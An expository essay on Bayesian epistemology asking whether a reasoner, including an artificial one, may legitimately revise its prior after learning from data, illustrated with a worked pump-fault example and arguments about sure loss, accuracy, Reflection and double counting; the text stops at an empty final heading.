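# Can an artificial reasoner legitimately revise its own prior after learning from data?

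## What a prior is, and five things "changing the prior" can mean

Bayesian epistemology studies how strongly a reasoner, whether a person or a computer program, should believe things, and how the strength of those beliefs should change with evidence. It measures strength of belief by a *credence*, a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The theory has two core requirements, which most Bayesians accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. First, a reasoner's credences at any one time must obey the laws of probability, so the credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the credences must change by *conditionalization*, the rule that each new credence equals the old credence conditional on the evidence.

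A *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before taking a given body of data into account. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a reasoner may go back and change the prior because of the data. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since people use "changing the prior" for several different acts.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a program monitors a pump and starts with a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis H that the pump is faulty. The evidence E is that a warning light has come on. The light comes on with probability 0.8 if the pump is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. These last two numbers are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence given each hypothesis. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, calls the term confusing because the "likelihood of the hypothesis" is a probability of the evidence.

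Before the program looks at the light there are four possibilities, and multiplying the prior by the likelihoods gives the credence in each.

| Possibility | Before seeing the light | After seeing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, light on | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Faulty, light off | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Sound, light on | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sound, light off | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0 |

Seeing the light on rules out the two "off" rows, so their credence drops to zero. The remaining credences, 0.4 and 0.1, add up to only 0.5, and the program doubles both to make them add up to 1. The ratio between them, four to one, stays as it was. The credence in H is now 0.8, and this is the *posterior*, the probability that results from updating the prior on the data. Bayes' theorem packs the same steps into one line:

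P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)] = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

The posterior happens to equal the likelihood of 0.8 because the prior was even. If the program had started with a credence of 0.1 in a fault, seeing the same light would have raised it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

### Five changes under one name

The five things "changing the prior" can mean are updating it, correcting a mistake in it, adding hypotheses it left out, learning a quantity it depends on, and replacing it with another prior.

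The pump program updated when it saw the light and moved from 0.5 to 0.8. No Bayesian objects to this. The posterior then acts as the prior for the next batch of data, as Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) note in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, so saying that the program's prior "has changed" from 0.5 to 0.8 may mean only that it learned something. Mayo (2017) sets this sense aside in *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?* and asks whether one may reject the prior one had and replace it with another.

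A reasoner corrects a mistake when, for example, an engineer finds that the 0.5 in the pump program was a typing error for 0.05 and puts in the right figure. Correcting a calculation error also counts, and conditionalization handles such errors surprisingly badly. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes a reasoner who updates wrongly on one piece of evidence and then receives another. Suppose a bug made the pump program move to 0.6 when it saw the light, and the program now gets a second report that is twice as probable if the pump is faulty as if it is sound. Conditionalizing from 0.6 gives 0.75, whereas without the bug the program would now be at about 0.89. On its most literal reading, the rule requires the first figure, which carries the error forward. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, treats the rule as describing an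 ideal reasoner, who never makes mistakes, and borrows a comparison with the norms of perfect tournament chess. That leaves open what a reasoner who has already made a mistake should do.

Almost everyone would let the engineer fix the typing error, which shows up in the records whatever the light does. People disagree about what else counts as an error, particularly when the only sign of a mistake is that the posterior looks wrong. The statistician Stephen Senn, whom Mayo quotes, holds that no possible results should make a Bayesian wish to change the prior. If some results would, the prior was wrong all along, even in the cases where the results would have raised no suspicion. This is a serious point, because people tend to check their assumptions only when they dislike the answer. Metodiev and colleagues are similarly strict about changes made before seeing the data. They hold that if just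 thinking through what a prior predicts gives a reasoner cause to adjust it, the original model was "faulty or incomplete".

Changing the prior can also mean adding hypotheses. Meacham gives the example of a reasoner with a credence of 0.4 in theory T and 0.6 in theory U who then hears of a third theory, V, incompatible with both. If V is attractive, it seems reasonable to give it some credence. But T and U already have all the credence, so the reasoner is certain that one of them is true, and conditionalization never lowers a certainty. Some philosophers treat that certainty as an error to be repaired. Others say the reasoner never made an error, because they had no credence in V before hearing of it, not even a credence of 0. On this view, adding hypotheses requires a separate rule.

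There is a further difficulty when the data themselves prompt the new hypotheses. The blogger dynomight, in *good if make prior after data instead of before*, starts with a credence of 50% that there are aliens on Earth, judges the existing stock of grainy videos and odd pilot reports to be equally improbable either way, and so ends at 50%, a result that dynomight finds insane. The remedy is to split the possibilities more finely:

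- no aliens, and people who do not hallucinate evidence (41%);
- no aliens, and people who do (9%);
- aliens who leave obvious traces (49%);
- aliens who permit only bad footage (1%).

Only the categories with prior probabilities of 9% and 1% fit the data, and they fit it equally well, so the posterior for aliens falls to 10%. The overall prior for aliens was 50% throughout. A critic in the comments objects that the likelihood was the main thing that changed, and that a reasoner who draws up the categories after seeing the data loses the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive. Dynomight's safeguard is to ask how probable one would have called each category before seeing any evidence. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether anyone can answer that honestly after seeing the data, which is doubtful.

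Learning a *hyperparameter*, a quantity that fixes the shape of a prior, looks like ordinary updating when the whole model is considered, although it looks like a change of prior when viewed on its own. Suppose that the pump comes from a factory whose fault rate is either 0.3 or 0.7, and that the program thinks the two rates equally probable. Its credence in a fault is then the average, 0.5, as before. When the light comes on, the credence in a fault rises to 0.63 if the rate is 0.3 and to 0.90 if it is 0.7. The program also becomes more confident in the higher rate, which made the light more probable, so the weights on the two rates move from 0.5 each to 0.38 and 0.62. The new weighted average is 0.8, the same as in the simple calculation. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) states the general result that, for a Bayesian, updating the average prior is equivalent to updating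 each prior separately and shifting the weights. A reasoner who left the weights unchanged would move too little, here only to about 0.77.

This is uncontroversial so far, because the program had a prior over the fault rates and only updated it. It becomes disputable when a reasoner takes a short cut and adopts whichever rate fits the data best. If the program settles on 0.7 because that rate made the light more probable, and then updates on the light, it ends at 0.90. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) recommends a technique of this type for artificial agents, called Bayesian model reduction. After receiving data, the agent selects, from a family of priors, the one under which those data were most probable. The paper warns that the agent should wait until it has enough data, since otherwise it will overfit, mistaking accidents of the sample for real patterns.

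Replacing the prior means giving it up for a different prior over the same hypotheses. The pump program would be doing this if, after seeing the light, it decided that its prior for a fault should have been 0.7 all along, and updated from there to 0.90. This is the hard case because none of the usual justifications applies. Nobody mistyped the prior, no new hypothesis has turned up, and the program had no wider model in which 0.7 was a candidate. If the program prefers 0.7 because of the light, it has used the light twice, once to choose the prior and once to update it. If the preference came from something other than evidence, conditionalization doesn't allow the change, because it changes credences only in response to new evidence.

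Still, the case against replacement is less clear than it looks. Meacham describes a reasoner choosing between two theories that the available evidence cannot separate, one simpler and the other better at unifying different phenomena. The reasoner comes to think that simplicity matters less than it had seemed, and shifts credence toward the unifying theory. Many people would call that reasonable, but conditionalization forbids it. The authorities Mayo cites also disagree with one another. The philosopher Henry Kyburg took the standard subjective view to be that a prior can be wrong only if it contains a logical error, and he thought this was a damning feature of the view. The statistician David Cox saw "nothing intrinsically inconsistent" in changing a prior in the light of data, though he thought the practice dangerous. By contrast, Gelman and Hennig write that adjusting the prior after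 observing the data "violates coherence", in a 2017 passage quoted in *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*.

Some of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish two uses of the word "prior", as Ye does in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*. In the first, a prior is the credence a reasoner held before a given piece of evidence came in. That is a fact about the past, so it makes no sense to speak of changing it. The pump program, for example, had a credence of 0.5 before the light came on, and nothing it does now will alter that. In the second, a prior is a hypothetical credence function that expresses the reasoner's *evidential standards*, its views on what supports what and on which hypotheses are plausible apart from the evidence. These standards can change, and the question of replacing a prior is about them.

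### Why the starting point matters

Changing a prior matters because evidence does not quickly wash out every difference between priors. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, two coherent reasoners who share an endless stream of evidence must each be certain that their credences will converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worry that the long run might be too long. Suppose one reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in H and another with 0.001. Each independent piece of evidence for H as strong as the warning light multiplies the odds on H by four, so after five such pieces the first reasoner is at 0.999 and the second has only just passed 0.5. With weak evidence, of probability 0.51 if H is true and 0.49 if it is false, the second reasoner needs 173 favourable pieces in a row to get that far, and in most real inquiries the evidence does not all point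 one way.

A credence of zero is worse, because no evidence can raise it. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. Giving every consistent hypothesis some positive credence would prevent this, but Lin (2025) points out in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* that it would also rule out one of the most common priors in statistics, which spreads credence evenly over all the possible biases of a coin. That prior gives any exact bias, such as 0.5, a probability of zero, although it gives every interval around that bias a positive probability.

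Coherence also doesn't settle which prior to start from. After observing a hundred ravens, all black, a reasoner with a coherent prior may become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on the prior. Philosophers call the search for further constraints the problem of the priors, and Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, still counts it among the main problems for Bayesianism. The problem also affects anyone assessing an artificial reasoner. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), a paper on changing what language models believe, argues that one cannot tell whether a model's conclusions are rational without knowing its background beliefs.

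Many learning machines have no explicit prior to inspect. They instead have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit its data equally well. Given three data points on a straight line, a program could draw the line or any of infinitely many curves through the same points. If it returns the line, something in its design or training procedure made it do so, and that has the same effect as a higher prior on straight lines would for a Bayesian. Engineers often want a bias towards simple patterns. Of the two traditional Bayesian views, one requires only that a prior be coherent, and the other requires that it also be as even as possible. Lin argues that neither view can justify the preference for simple patterns in curve fitting that assumes no particular family of curves in advance.

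### The question

On the strict view, a reasoner that has learned from data may only update its prior, never replace it because of what it learned. The best-known argument for this view is that a reasoner who plans to do anything other than update will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Defenders of *ur-priors* hold that a reasoner's credences rest on a function that has no evidence built in and encodes how to respond to any body of evidence, and that the reasoner may discard credences that depart from this function. Those who favour *reflective equilibrium* would adjust general principles and particular judgments to each other until they agree, so an unacceptable conclusion can count against the prior that led to it. Practitioners of *empirical Bayes* estimate the prior from the data and then update it on the same data. For hypotheses that nobody had thought of,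 some philosophers defend a separate rule, which adds the new hypothesis and keeps the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions to each other.

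## Why a coherent reasoner seems bound to keep its prior

Suppose again that the pump program has a credence of 0.5 that the pump is faulty (H), and that the warning light comes on (E) with probability 0.8 if the pump is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. When the light comes on, conditionalization raises the program's credence in H to 0.8. If the program instead responded to the light by replacing its prior with 0.7 and then conditionalizing on E, its credence would be about 0.9. The main arguments against replacing the prior are meant to show that 0.9 is a mistake by the program's own standards, whatever the true rate of faults is.

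### The sure-loss argument

The best-known argument, associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller, is about bets. It has four premises.

1. A reasoner with credence x in a claim should regard x as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. Conditional credences set fair prices for conditional bets, in which the seller refunds the price if the condition fails.
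2. The reasoner has a plan that fixes one new credence for each thing it might learn.
3. It will learn exactly one item from a known list of alternatives, and will become certain of it. Here the list is "light on" and "light off".
4. It is irrational to have credences and a plan that together commit one to a loss whatever happens.

Suppose the program plans to move to 0.9 if the light comes on. A bookmaker who knows this can offer it three trades, each at a price that the program considers fair at the time:

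- Beforehand, the program sells for 0.80 a bet that pays 1 if the pump is faulty, conditional on the light coming on.
- Also beforehand, it pays 0.05 for a side bet that pays 0.10 if the light comes on, which is fair because its credence in E is 0.5.
- If the light comes on, the program buys the first bet back for 0.90.

If the light comes on, the program has sold a bet at 0.80 and bought the same bet at 0.90, so it loses 0.10 whether or not the pump is faulty. The side bet brings in 0.05, reducing the loss to 0.05. If the light stays off, the first bet is void and the program loses the 0.05 it paid for the side bet, so it loses 0.05 in every case. If the program had planned to move to 0.7 instead, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades.

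Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, states the general theorem. Any plan that fixes a single response to each piece of evidence but departs from conditionalization is open to a sure loss of this kind, while a plan to conditionalize never is. The second part matters because, if every plan were open to such a loss, the argument would give no reason to prefer one plan to another.

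The argument doesn't really depend on gambling. The program that plans to hold 0.9 would now sell the conditional bet at 0.85, but if the light came on, it would refuse to sell a bet on H at that price. Its earlier and later choices conflict, even though it learned only what it had allowed for. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites the result that, under the standard axioms of decision theory, conditioning is the only way of updating that always avoids such conflicts.

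Rescorla points out in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that, in familiar versions of the argument, the third premise has a less obvious assumption, that whatever the reasoner becomes certain of is true. If a bad sensor made the program certain that a light was on when it was off, the conditional bet would be void, and the program would have paid 0.90 for a fresh bet on a fault. It would come out ahead if the pump happened to be faulty.

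### Expected accuracy and immodesty

Losing money is a practical harm, so it may not show that anything is wrong with a belief. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, therefore replace money with epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to have certain credences given how the world is. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility.

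A simple measure of this type is squared error, the square of the gap between a credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower error is better. Given that the light is on, the program's original credences make a fault 0.8 probable, so the expected errors are:

- for a credence of 0.8: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- for a credence of 0.9: 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

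The expected error of a credence x is 0.16 + (x − 0.8)². This is lowest at x = 0.8, and any other credence raises the expected error by the square of its distance from 0.8.

The result depends on the measure of error. Suppose we use the plain gap between credence and truth, without squaring it. A reasoner with a credence of 0.8 then has an expected error of 0.32 if it keeps that credence, 0.26 if it moves to 0.9, and 0.20 if it moves to 1. A reasoner trying to minimize this error would jump to certainty on modest evidence. Accuracy arguments exclude such measures by requiring a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule is proper if every set of coherent credences, judged by its own probabilities, has a better expected score than any other set. Philosophers call this feature of coherent credences, including priors, *immodesty*. Squared error and a logarithmic measure are both proper.

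Why should we accept only proper rules? Gallow, in *Learning & Value Change*, sets out an argument that derives from the philosopher Graham Oddie:

1. For any coherent credences, there is some evidence that would make it permissible to hold them.
2. If other credences have at least as good an expected score as one's own, one may adopt them, even without new evidence.
3. One may not change one's credences without new evidence.
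4. So other credences must never have as good an expected score as one's own, which is to say that the scoring rule must be proper.

Using this defence of proper rules against replacing a prior is problematic, because its third premise is very close to the intended conclusion. The accuracy argument can survive without it, since there are other defences of proper rules. Gallow also objects that existing accuracy arguments assume a reasoner who learns E should become certain of E. That assumption is a norm about evidence, and Gallow argues that the pursuit of accuracy alone cannot justify it.

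Immodesty also gives less support to the original prior than it seems to, because every prior has the lowest expected error when its own probabilities are used to calculate it. Before the light comes on, the program with a prior of 0.5 calculates an expected error of 0.25 for its own prior and 0.29 for a prior of 0.7. But a program that started at 0.7 would calculate 0.21 for its own prior and 0.25 for 0.5. Likewise, after the light comes on, a program at 0.9 calculates an expected error of 0.09 for itself and 0.10 for a program at 0.8. Immodesty is therefore no evidence that a reasoner's present credences are good. It does mean that those credences give the reasoner no grounds for moving to any other particular set, which matters for whether a self-modifying agent would rewrite its own prior.

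Briggs and Pettigrew (2018), in *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, score the prior and the updating plan together instead of using the prior to evaluate the plan. They show that if the two don't fit, some other pair is more accurate however things turn out. This counts against combining a prior of 0.5 with a plan to hold 0.9 after seeing the light, but it leaves open which of the two is wrong. A program that had started at 0.7 could have had the same plan, and the two would have fit. The sure-loss argument has the same limitation.

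### The Reflection principle

The *Reflection principle* requires a reasoner's present credence to equal the average of the credences it expects it might hold later, weighted by how probable each is. The conditionalizing program expects to have a credence of 0.8 if the light comes on and 0.2 if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally probable, so the average is 0.5, its present credence. If it plans to hold 0.9 instead of 0.8, the average rises to 0.55, which means it expects to become more suspicious of the pump on average. If it had a good reason for the extra suspicion, it could be more suspicious already.

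Checking Reflection for a single claim is not enough. A program that overreacts in both directions, moving to 0.9 if the light comes on and 0.1 if it doesn't, has the right average credence in H. But its present credence that the pump is faulty *and* the light will come on is 0.4, while its later credences in that combination average 0.45. Only the plan to conditionalize satisfies Reflection for every claim the program has a credence in.

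But Reflection fails as a general rule. Huttegger (2024) notes in *Superconditioning* that credences can change through forgetting, manipulation or misinformation. A reasoner who expects somebody to tamper with its memory tonight has no reason to adopt tomorrow's credences now. Philosophers therefore often restrict the principle to changes in which the reasoner gains information. The restricted principle is hard to use against replacing a prior, because one would first have to know whether a reasoner who abandons its prior has understood something about the old prior or has simply gone wrong, and the two sides disagree about that.

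### Changes that nobody planned

The arguments so far are mainly about plans that a reasoner has before the evidence comes in. Pettigrew distinguishes norms for plans, for dispositions, and for what reasoners actually do, and the ban on replacing a prior is a norm of the third kind. Philosophers usually get from plans to actual changes by assuming that a reasoner always knows the list of things it might learn, that it must plan a response to each, and that it must then carry out the plan. Each assumption has been denied, and Bas van Fraassen denied that a reasoner has to plan at all.

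This reply is powerful because people who revise a prior usually haven't planned to. Otte (2006) explains in *A Problem with Bayesian Conditionalization* that the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit without knowing in advance whether the new credence will be above or below the one that conditionalization requires. If the bookmaker buys the conditional bet at 0.80, expecting the program to go to 0.9, and the program goes to 0.7 instead, the program will pay only 0.70 to buy the bet back, and the bookmaker will lose 0.10.

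Otte's own example is Al, a rock climber whose credence that his route goes left, given that he meets a certain kind of fork, is 0.2. He reaches the fork, looks at the horrible crack on the right, and finds that his credence in left is now 0.9. He believes this new credence came directly from what he saw, in which case conditionalization would not apply to it, but it actually came from his other beliefs. Al follows no rule that would let anyone predict when he will make such a mistake or what credence he will end up with. Otte considers him rational. That may be too generous, since Al is wrong about his own reasoning, but the point about the bookmaker holds either way.

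One answer to van Fraassen is that a reasoner with no plan may still have dispositions. Pettigrew notes that if it does, any actual departure from conditionalization will result from a disposition to depart, and the sure-loss argument applies to dispositions just as it does to plans. This answer is probably stronger for programs than for people. If a program's code fixes one output for each input, a bookmaker who has read the code knows that the program will output 0.9 in response to the light, even if nobody intended that.

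Another answer is that a change can be bad even when nobody can exploit it. Carr's *Don't Stop Believing* argues against "time-slice" views, on which rationality depends only on the reasoner's state at each moment, and defends norms that bind a reasoner over time. Carr describes someone whose beliefs change wholesale, at random, perhaps every minute. Asked where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, then Guelph. Her credences are coherent at each moment, and no bookmaker could predict the next set, yet she is clearly doing worse than someone with stable opinions. If that is right, a reasoner can't defend changing its prior merely by pointing out that it followed no rule a bookmaker could exploit.

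Carr proposes that a reasoner should change its beliefs only by updating on new evidence. This norm would forbid replacing a prior, planned or not, but Carr's examples don't require a norm that strong. Besides the erratic believer, Carr describes a man with firm opinions on capital punishment who reads a study that counts against them and then loses every trace of it. Both people lose information, whereas the pump program could keep its full record, adopt a prior of 0.7 and process everything again without losing any. Carr also gives an analogy, credited to Wolfgang Schwarz, in which we are building a robot to gather information in unknown surroundings. We would program it to change its beliefs only on new evidence, so that it would not lose what it had found. The designers therefore have a reason to make the robot keep its data, but it is less clear that they have a reason to make it keep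 a bad prior.

Carr also considers a weaker norm, prompted by David Christensen's example of someone who can replace their credences on a topic with those of a better-informed colleague. In Carr's version, a coin is either fair or has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, with equal probability. You learn that it landed heads, and your colleague learns whether it is fair. You may swap your credences for your colleague's, but you would then forget how the coin landed. Swapping lowers the expected squared error, summed over the four possible combinations of coin and outcome, from 0.48 to 0.275. This doesn't contradict immodesty, because you don't know in advance which credences you will receive. If we count such swaps as rational, Carr suggests, a reasoner may change its credences in whatever way maximizes their expected accuracy. That could justify adopting the opinions of a better-informed source,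 but it doesn't justify a change by a program that has merely come to prefer 0.7 by itself.

### Redescribing a change as learning

The sure-loss argument is much weaker if a plan may allow more than one response to the same evidence. Suppose the program goes to 0.2 if the light stays off and to either 0.9 or 0.7 if it comes on, and nobody can predict which of the two it will be. Pettigrew's results imply that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from this program, even though it never moves to 0.8.

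To see why, imagine that the pump sometimes rattles, and that the program has no way of representing a rattle. A fuller description of the situation might assign these probabilities:

| What happens | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, rattle | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Light on, no rattle | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Light off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each column still adds up to 0.5, and the light alone still supports a credence of 0.8. But the light together with a rattle supports 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.9, and the light without a rattle supports 0.7. A jump to 0.9, which looked like the result of replacing the prior, is ordinary conditionalization in this larger space.

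Redescribing a change in this way is called *superconditioning*, and it goes back to a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. When there are finitely many possibilities, a shift from one set of credences to another can be represented as conditionalization in some larger space if and only if no possibility rises from a credence of zero, which is a very weak condition. Pettigrew concludes that, once plans may allow several responses, the sure-loss argument requires practically nothing of an actual change except that the reasoner end up certain of what it learned.

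The accuracy argument is in a similar position. If we average over the two permitted responses, the program's expected error after seeing the light is 0.17, worse than the 0.16 it would get by conditionalizing. If we allow that the response may depend on the state of the pump, as it would if a rattle were causing it, the expected error can be lower. With the probabilities in the table it is 0.15, which is better than conditionalizing on the light alone. Pettigrew considers the averaging method reasonable but sees no argument that makes it compulsory. Which figure applies depends on whether the program's jump carries any information about the pump, and we cannot tell that from the program's credences in H.

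Huttegger makes the test stricter by looking at all the credences a reasoner might have moved to, not just those it did move to. These possible shifts can be represented as conditionalization if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible later credences, which is a generalized form of Reflection. A program that would go to 0.9 with the light and 0.6 without it fails, because no weighted average of those numbers equals its prior of 0.5. Huttegger takes failing the test as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that the change did not come from learning.

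Passing the test proves much less. Huttegger considers a reasoner that could end up in either of two belief states. In each state, it has a credence of only 0.1 that it is in that state and 0.9 that it is in the other. Both states are clearly flawed, yet a prior halfway between them passes the test. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proposition exists in some mathematical space, and the reasoner may never have observed anything corresponding to it.

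An outside observer has even less evidence. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) imagines an analyst who knows exactly what a large group of agents believed before and after receiving some signals, but not how they planned to respond to them. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agents started with some credence in each, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating. For example, a thousand pump programs that all move from 0.5 to 0.9 could all be conditionalizing, even though the shift looks like a flagrant breach of Reflection. Each could have given a probability of 5/9 to a signal that would raise its credence to 0.9 and 4/9 to a signal that would lower it to 0, and all of them received the first signal.

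Such programs would be badly wrong about which signals to expect, and Molavi shows that earlier, stricter tests work by ruling out errors like this. If the agents have correct beliefs about how often each signal occurs, the average of their later credences must equal the prior, a condition the thousand programs fail to meet.

Knowing what a reasoner learned also helps show whether it conditionalized. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains that Bayesian updating can change the relative probability of two events only if at least one of them includes possibilities that the evidence rules out. Seeing the light on rules out no part of "faulty with the light on" or "sound with the light on", so the ratio between them has to stay at four to one. In a program whose credence in a fault has moved to 0.9, the ratio is nine to one. An engineer who can establish that the program learned only about the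 light can be sure that it did not conditionalize. Without that information, the engineer can't tell whether a program that moved from 0.5 to 0.9 detected a rattle or swapped its prior.

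## Double counting: when the same data shape both the prior and the update

The sure-loss and accuracy arguments show that a prior and an updating plan must fit each other, but not which of them is wrong when they don't. The charge of double counting is more specific. It holds that a reasoner gives the data too much weight if it lets them influence its prior and then updates that prior on the same data. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017) remark in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors* that people who talk of "using data twice" don't usually mean anything very precise. Here, *double counting* means letting the same data raise or lower a hypothesis's probability first through the prior and again through the likelihood.

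### What the second count does

In the extreme case, a reasoner updates on the data, takes the posterior as its new prior, and updates on the same data again. Each update multiplies by the likelihood, so the likelihood enters squared:

credence in H after counting twice ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)²

When the warning light comes on, the pump program raises its credence in a fault from 0.5 to 0.8, or odds of four to one. If it updates again on the same light, the odds rise to sixteen to one, a credence of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941. After ten updates the odds would be more than a million to one, even though the light came on only once.

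A credence of 0.941 would be correct if two independent lights had come on. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, describe the mistake as treating one piece of evidence as if it were two. In their example, a detective finds an earring and some hair at a crime scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most plausible killer. The detective would be wrong to then count the earring and the hair as further support for this conclusion, because they were the reason for reaching it.

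Few people would do this deliberately, but partial double counting is easy to do by accident. If the light leads the program to raise its prior from 0.5 to 0.7, that change already makes about 0.6 of the shift in log odds that the light justifies, so a full update then counts the light about 1.6 times. Mayo cites a remark by the statistician James Berger that experts have typically seen the data before anyone asks them for a prior. Some analysts also centre a vague prior on the region that the data favour. A passage quoted in *Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"* (2008) calls this a "quite problematic double use of the data". The size of the error depends on the width of the prior. If a measurement has a standard error of 1 and a bell-shaped prior is centred on the reading, the final uncertainty is about 11% too small when the prior's standard deviation is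 2, but only 0.5% too small when it is 10.

The main harm of double counting is false confidence, as a coin example shows. Suppose a reasoner considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible and then sees 9 heads in 10 tosses. A Beta distribution, which has two parameters, can describe the reasoner's credences. The prior is Beta(1, 1), and each head adds 1 to the first parameter while each tail adds 1 to the second.

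| | Counted once | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for the probability of heads | Beta(10, 2) | Beta(19, 3) |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Credence that the coin favours tails | 1 in 170 | 1 in 9,000 |

The best estimate hardly changes, but the reasoner becomes far too sure of it. Beta(19, 3) is the right posterior for someone who has seen 18 heads in 20 tosses, but this reasoner saw only ten tosses and counted each one twice.

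Counting data twice adds just as much confidence when the data mislead. If the coin is fair and the nine heads were a fluke, a reasoner who counts them twice still ends up with the figures in the right-hand column. Or suppose that half of all pumps really are faulty. Then 80% of the pumps whose light is on are faulty, and a program that counts the light once gets that probability. A program that counts it twice gets about 94%, which implies that about 6 in 100 of its fault reports will be wrong, when the actual number is 20.

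In a comment on Mayo's post, Stephen Senn points out that keeping a prior can also produce false confidence. Suppose an analyst checks a prior against the data, ready to replace it if it looks bad, and decides to keep it. The posterior is then too strong, because it is calculated as if the analyst would have kept the prior whatever the data showed. The problem is hard to spot because the analyst has changed nothing and no likelihood has been squared.

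### When data may influence a prior

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to split the data, setting the prior from one part and updating on the other. Suppose the first five tosses gave four heads and a tail, and the last five were all heads. The first five take the reasoner from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(5, 2), and the last five take it to Beta(10, 2), as before. Any other split gives the same result. The prior for the second batch depends heavily on data, but no toss is counted twice, so this is ordinary sequential updating.

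The data used to set the prior and the data used to update it have to be separate evidence. If a control system writes every warning to two log files, a program that sets its prior from one file and updates on the other counts every warning twice.

A prior may also depend on a feature of the data that is irrelevant to the hypothesis. If an experimenter fixes the number of tosses in advance, that number is not evidence about the coin, so a rule that chooses the prior from that number alone doesn't count any evidence twice. Egidi and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect from Darnieder's 2011 work. But the theorem also implies that learning such a feature shouldn't change the prior, so a reasoner whose prior varies with the number of tosses needs some other reason for the variation.

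Darnieder also proposed a correction for cases where the reasoner has seen something relevant. The idea is to condition the likelihood on whatever summary of the data influenced the prior. If y is the full data, T the summary and θ the unknown quantity, then

P(θ | y) ∝ P(y | θ, T) × P(θ | T) = [P(y | θ) / P(T | θ)] × P(θ | T)

Dividing by P(T | θ) takes out the evidence that the prior already includes.

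Suppose a coin is either fair or has a probability of 0.8 of landing heads, and a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Before settling on a prior, the reasoner glances at the results of ten tosses and notices only that most were heads. That has a probability of 0.97 if the coin is biased and 0.38 if it is fair, so the reasoner sets the prior for bias at 0.72. The reasoner then counts nine heads, which is 27.5 times as probable if the coin is biased. Multiplying the prior odds by 27.5 gives a credence of 0.986, which is too high because the prior already reflects the fact that most tosses were heads. Given that fact, nine heads is only 10.7 times as probable if the coin is biased. Multiplying by 10.7 instead gives 0.965, the same as a single update from 0.5 on the full count.

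If the summary had been the number of heads, the corrected likelihood would have been the same for both coins and the second update would have changed nothing. If the summary is one part of the data, the correction amounts to data splitting. In practice, the hard part is knowing what the summary was. A program can keep a record of what its prior depended on, but a person who has looked through the results usually can't say which features affected their prior.

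### Checking a model against the data that fitted it

Statisticians also speak of double use of the data when they check models, but there the problem is with the check, not the posterior. In a *posterior predictive check*, an analyst fits a model to the data, uses the posterior to simulate new data sets, and measures how often these are at least as extreme as the real data in some respect. This fraction is a p-value, and a very small one suggests that the model is wrong.

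In *P Values for Composite Null Models*, Bayarri and Berger (2000) show how such a check can fail. Their model assumes that observations follow a bell curve centred on zero, with an unknown spread, and the check measures how far the average is from zero. Suppose the observations are 9, 10, 10 and 11, which plainly don't centre on zero. The model fits them only if the spread is very large, and with that spread an average of 10 is not unusual. The p-value is 0.12, and with four observations it can never fall below that, however far from zero they are.

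Bayarri and Berger remove the tested feature from the posterior before simulating, by dividing the likelihood by the probability of that feature, as in Darnieder's correction. This leaves the scatter of the four observations around their own average, which is small, and the p-value drops to 0.00015. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura found that in large samples, when the model is true, the corrected p-values fall below 0.05 about 5% of the time, as they should, whereas the uncorrected ones can bunch around 0.5. According to *Rejoinder* (2000), the statistician Michael Evans argued that only splitting the data into two independent subsets, one to fit the model and one to test it, avoids double use.

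Gelman (2010) rejects the charge of double counting altogether, arguing that the analyst conditions on the data exactly once. Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, describes a case where a posterior predictive check rightly finds no problem. The prior for a quantity is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100, and a measurement accurate to about 1 comes out at 500. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while one recalibrated against the prior is 3 in 10 million. Gelman prefers the first because the posterior is almost exactly at the measured value and will predict well. But the example also shows that a posterior predictive check is a poor test of whether a prior was wrong, since here it passes a prior that the data contradict.

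### Can data that tuned a model also support it?

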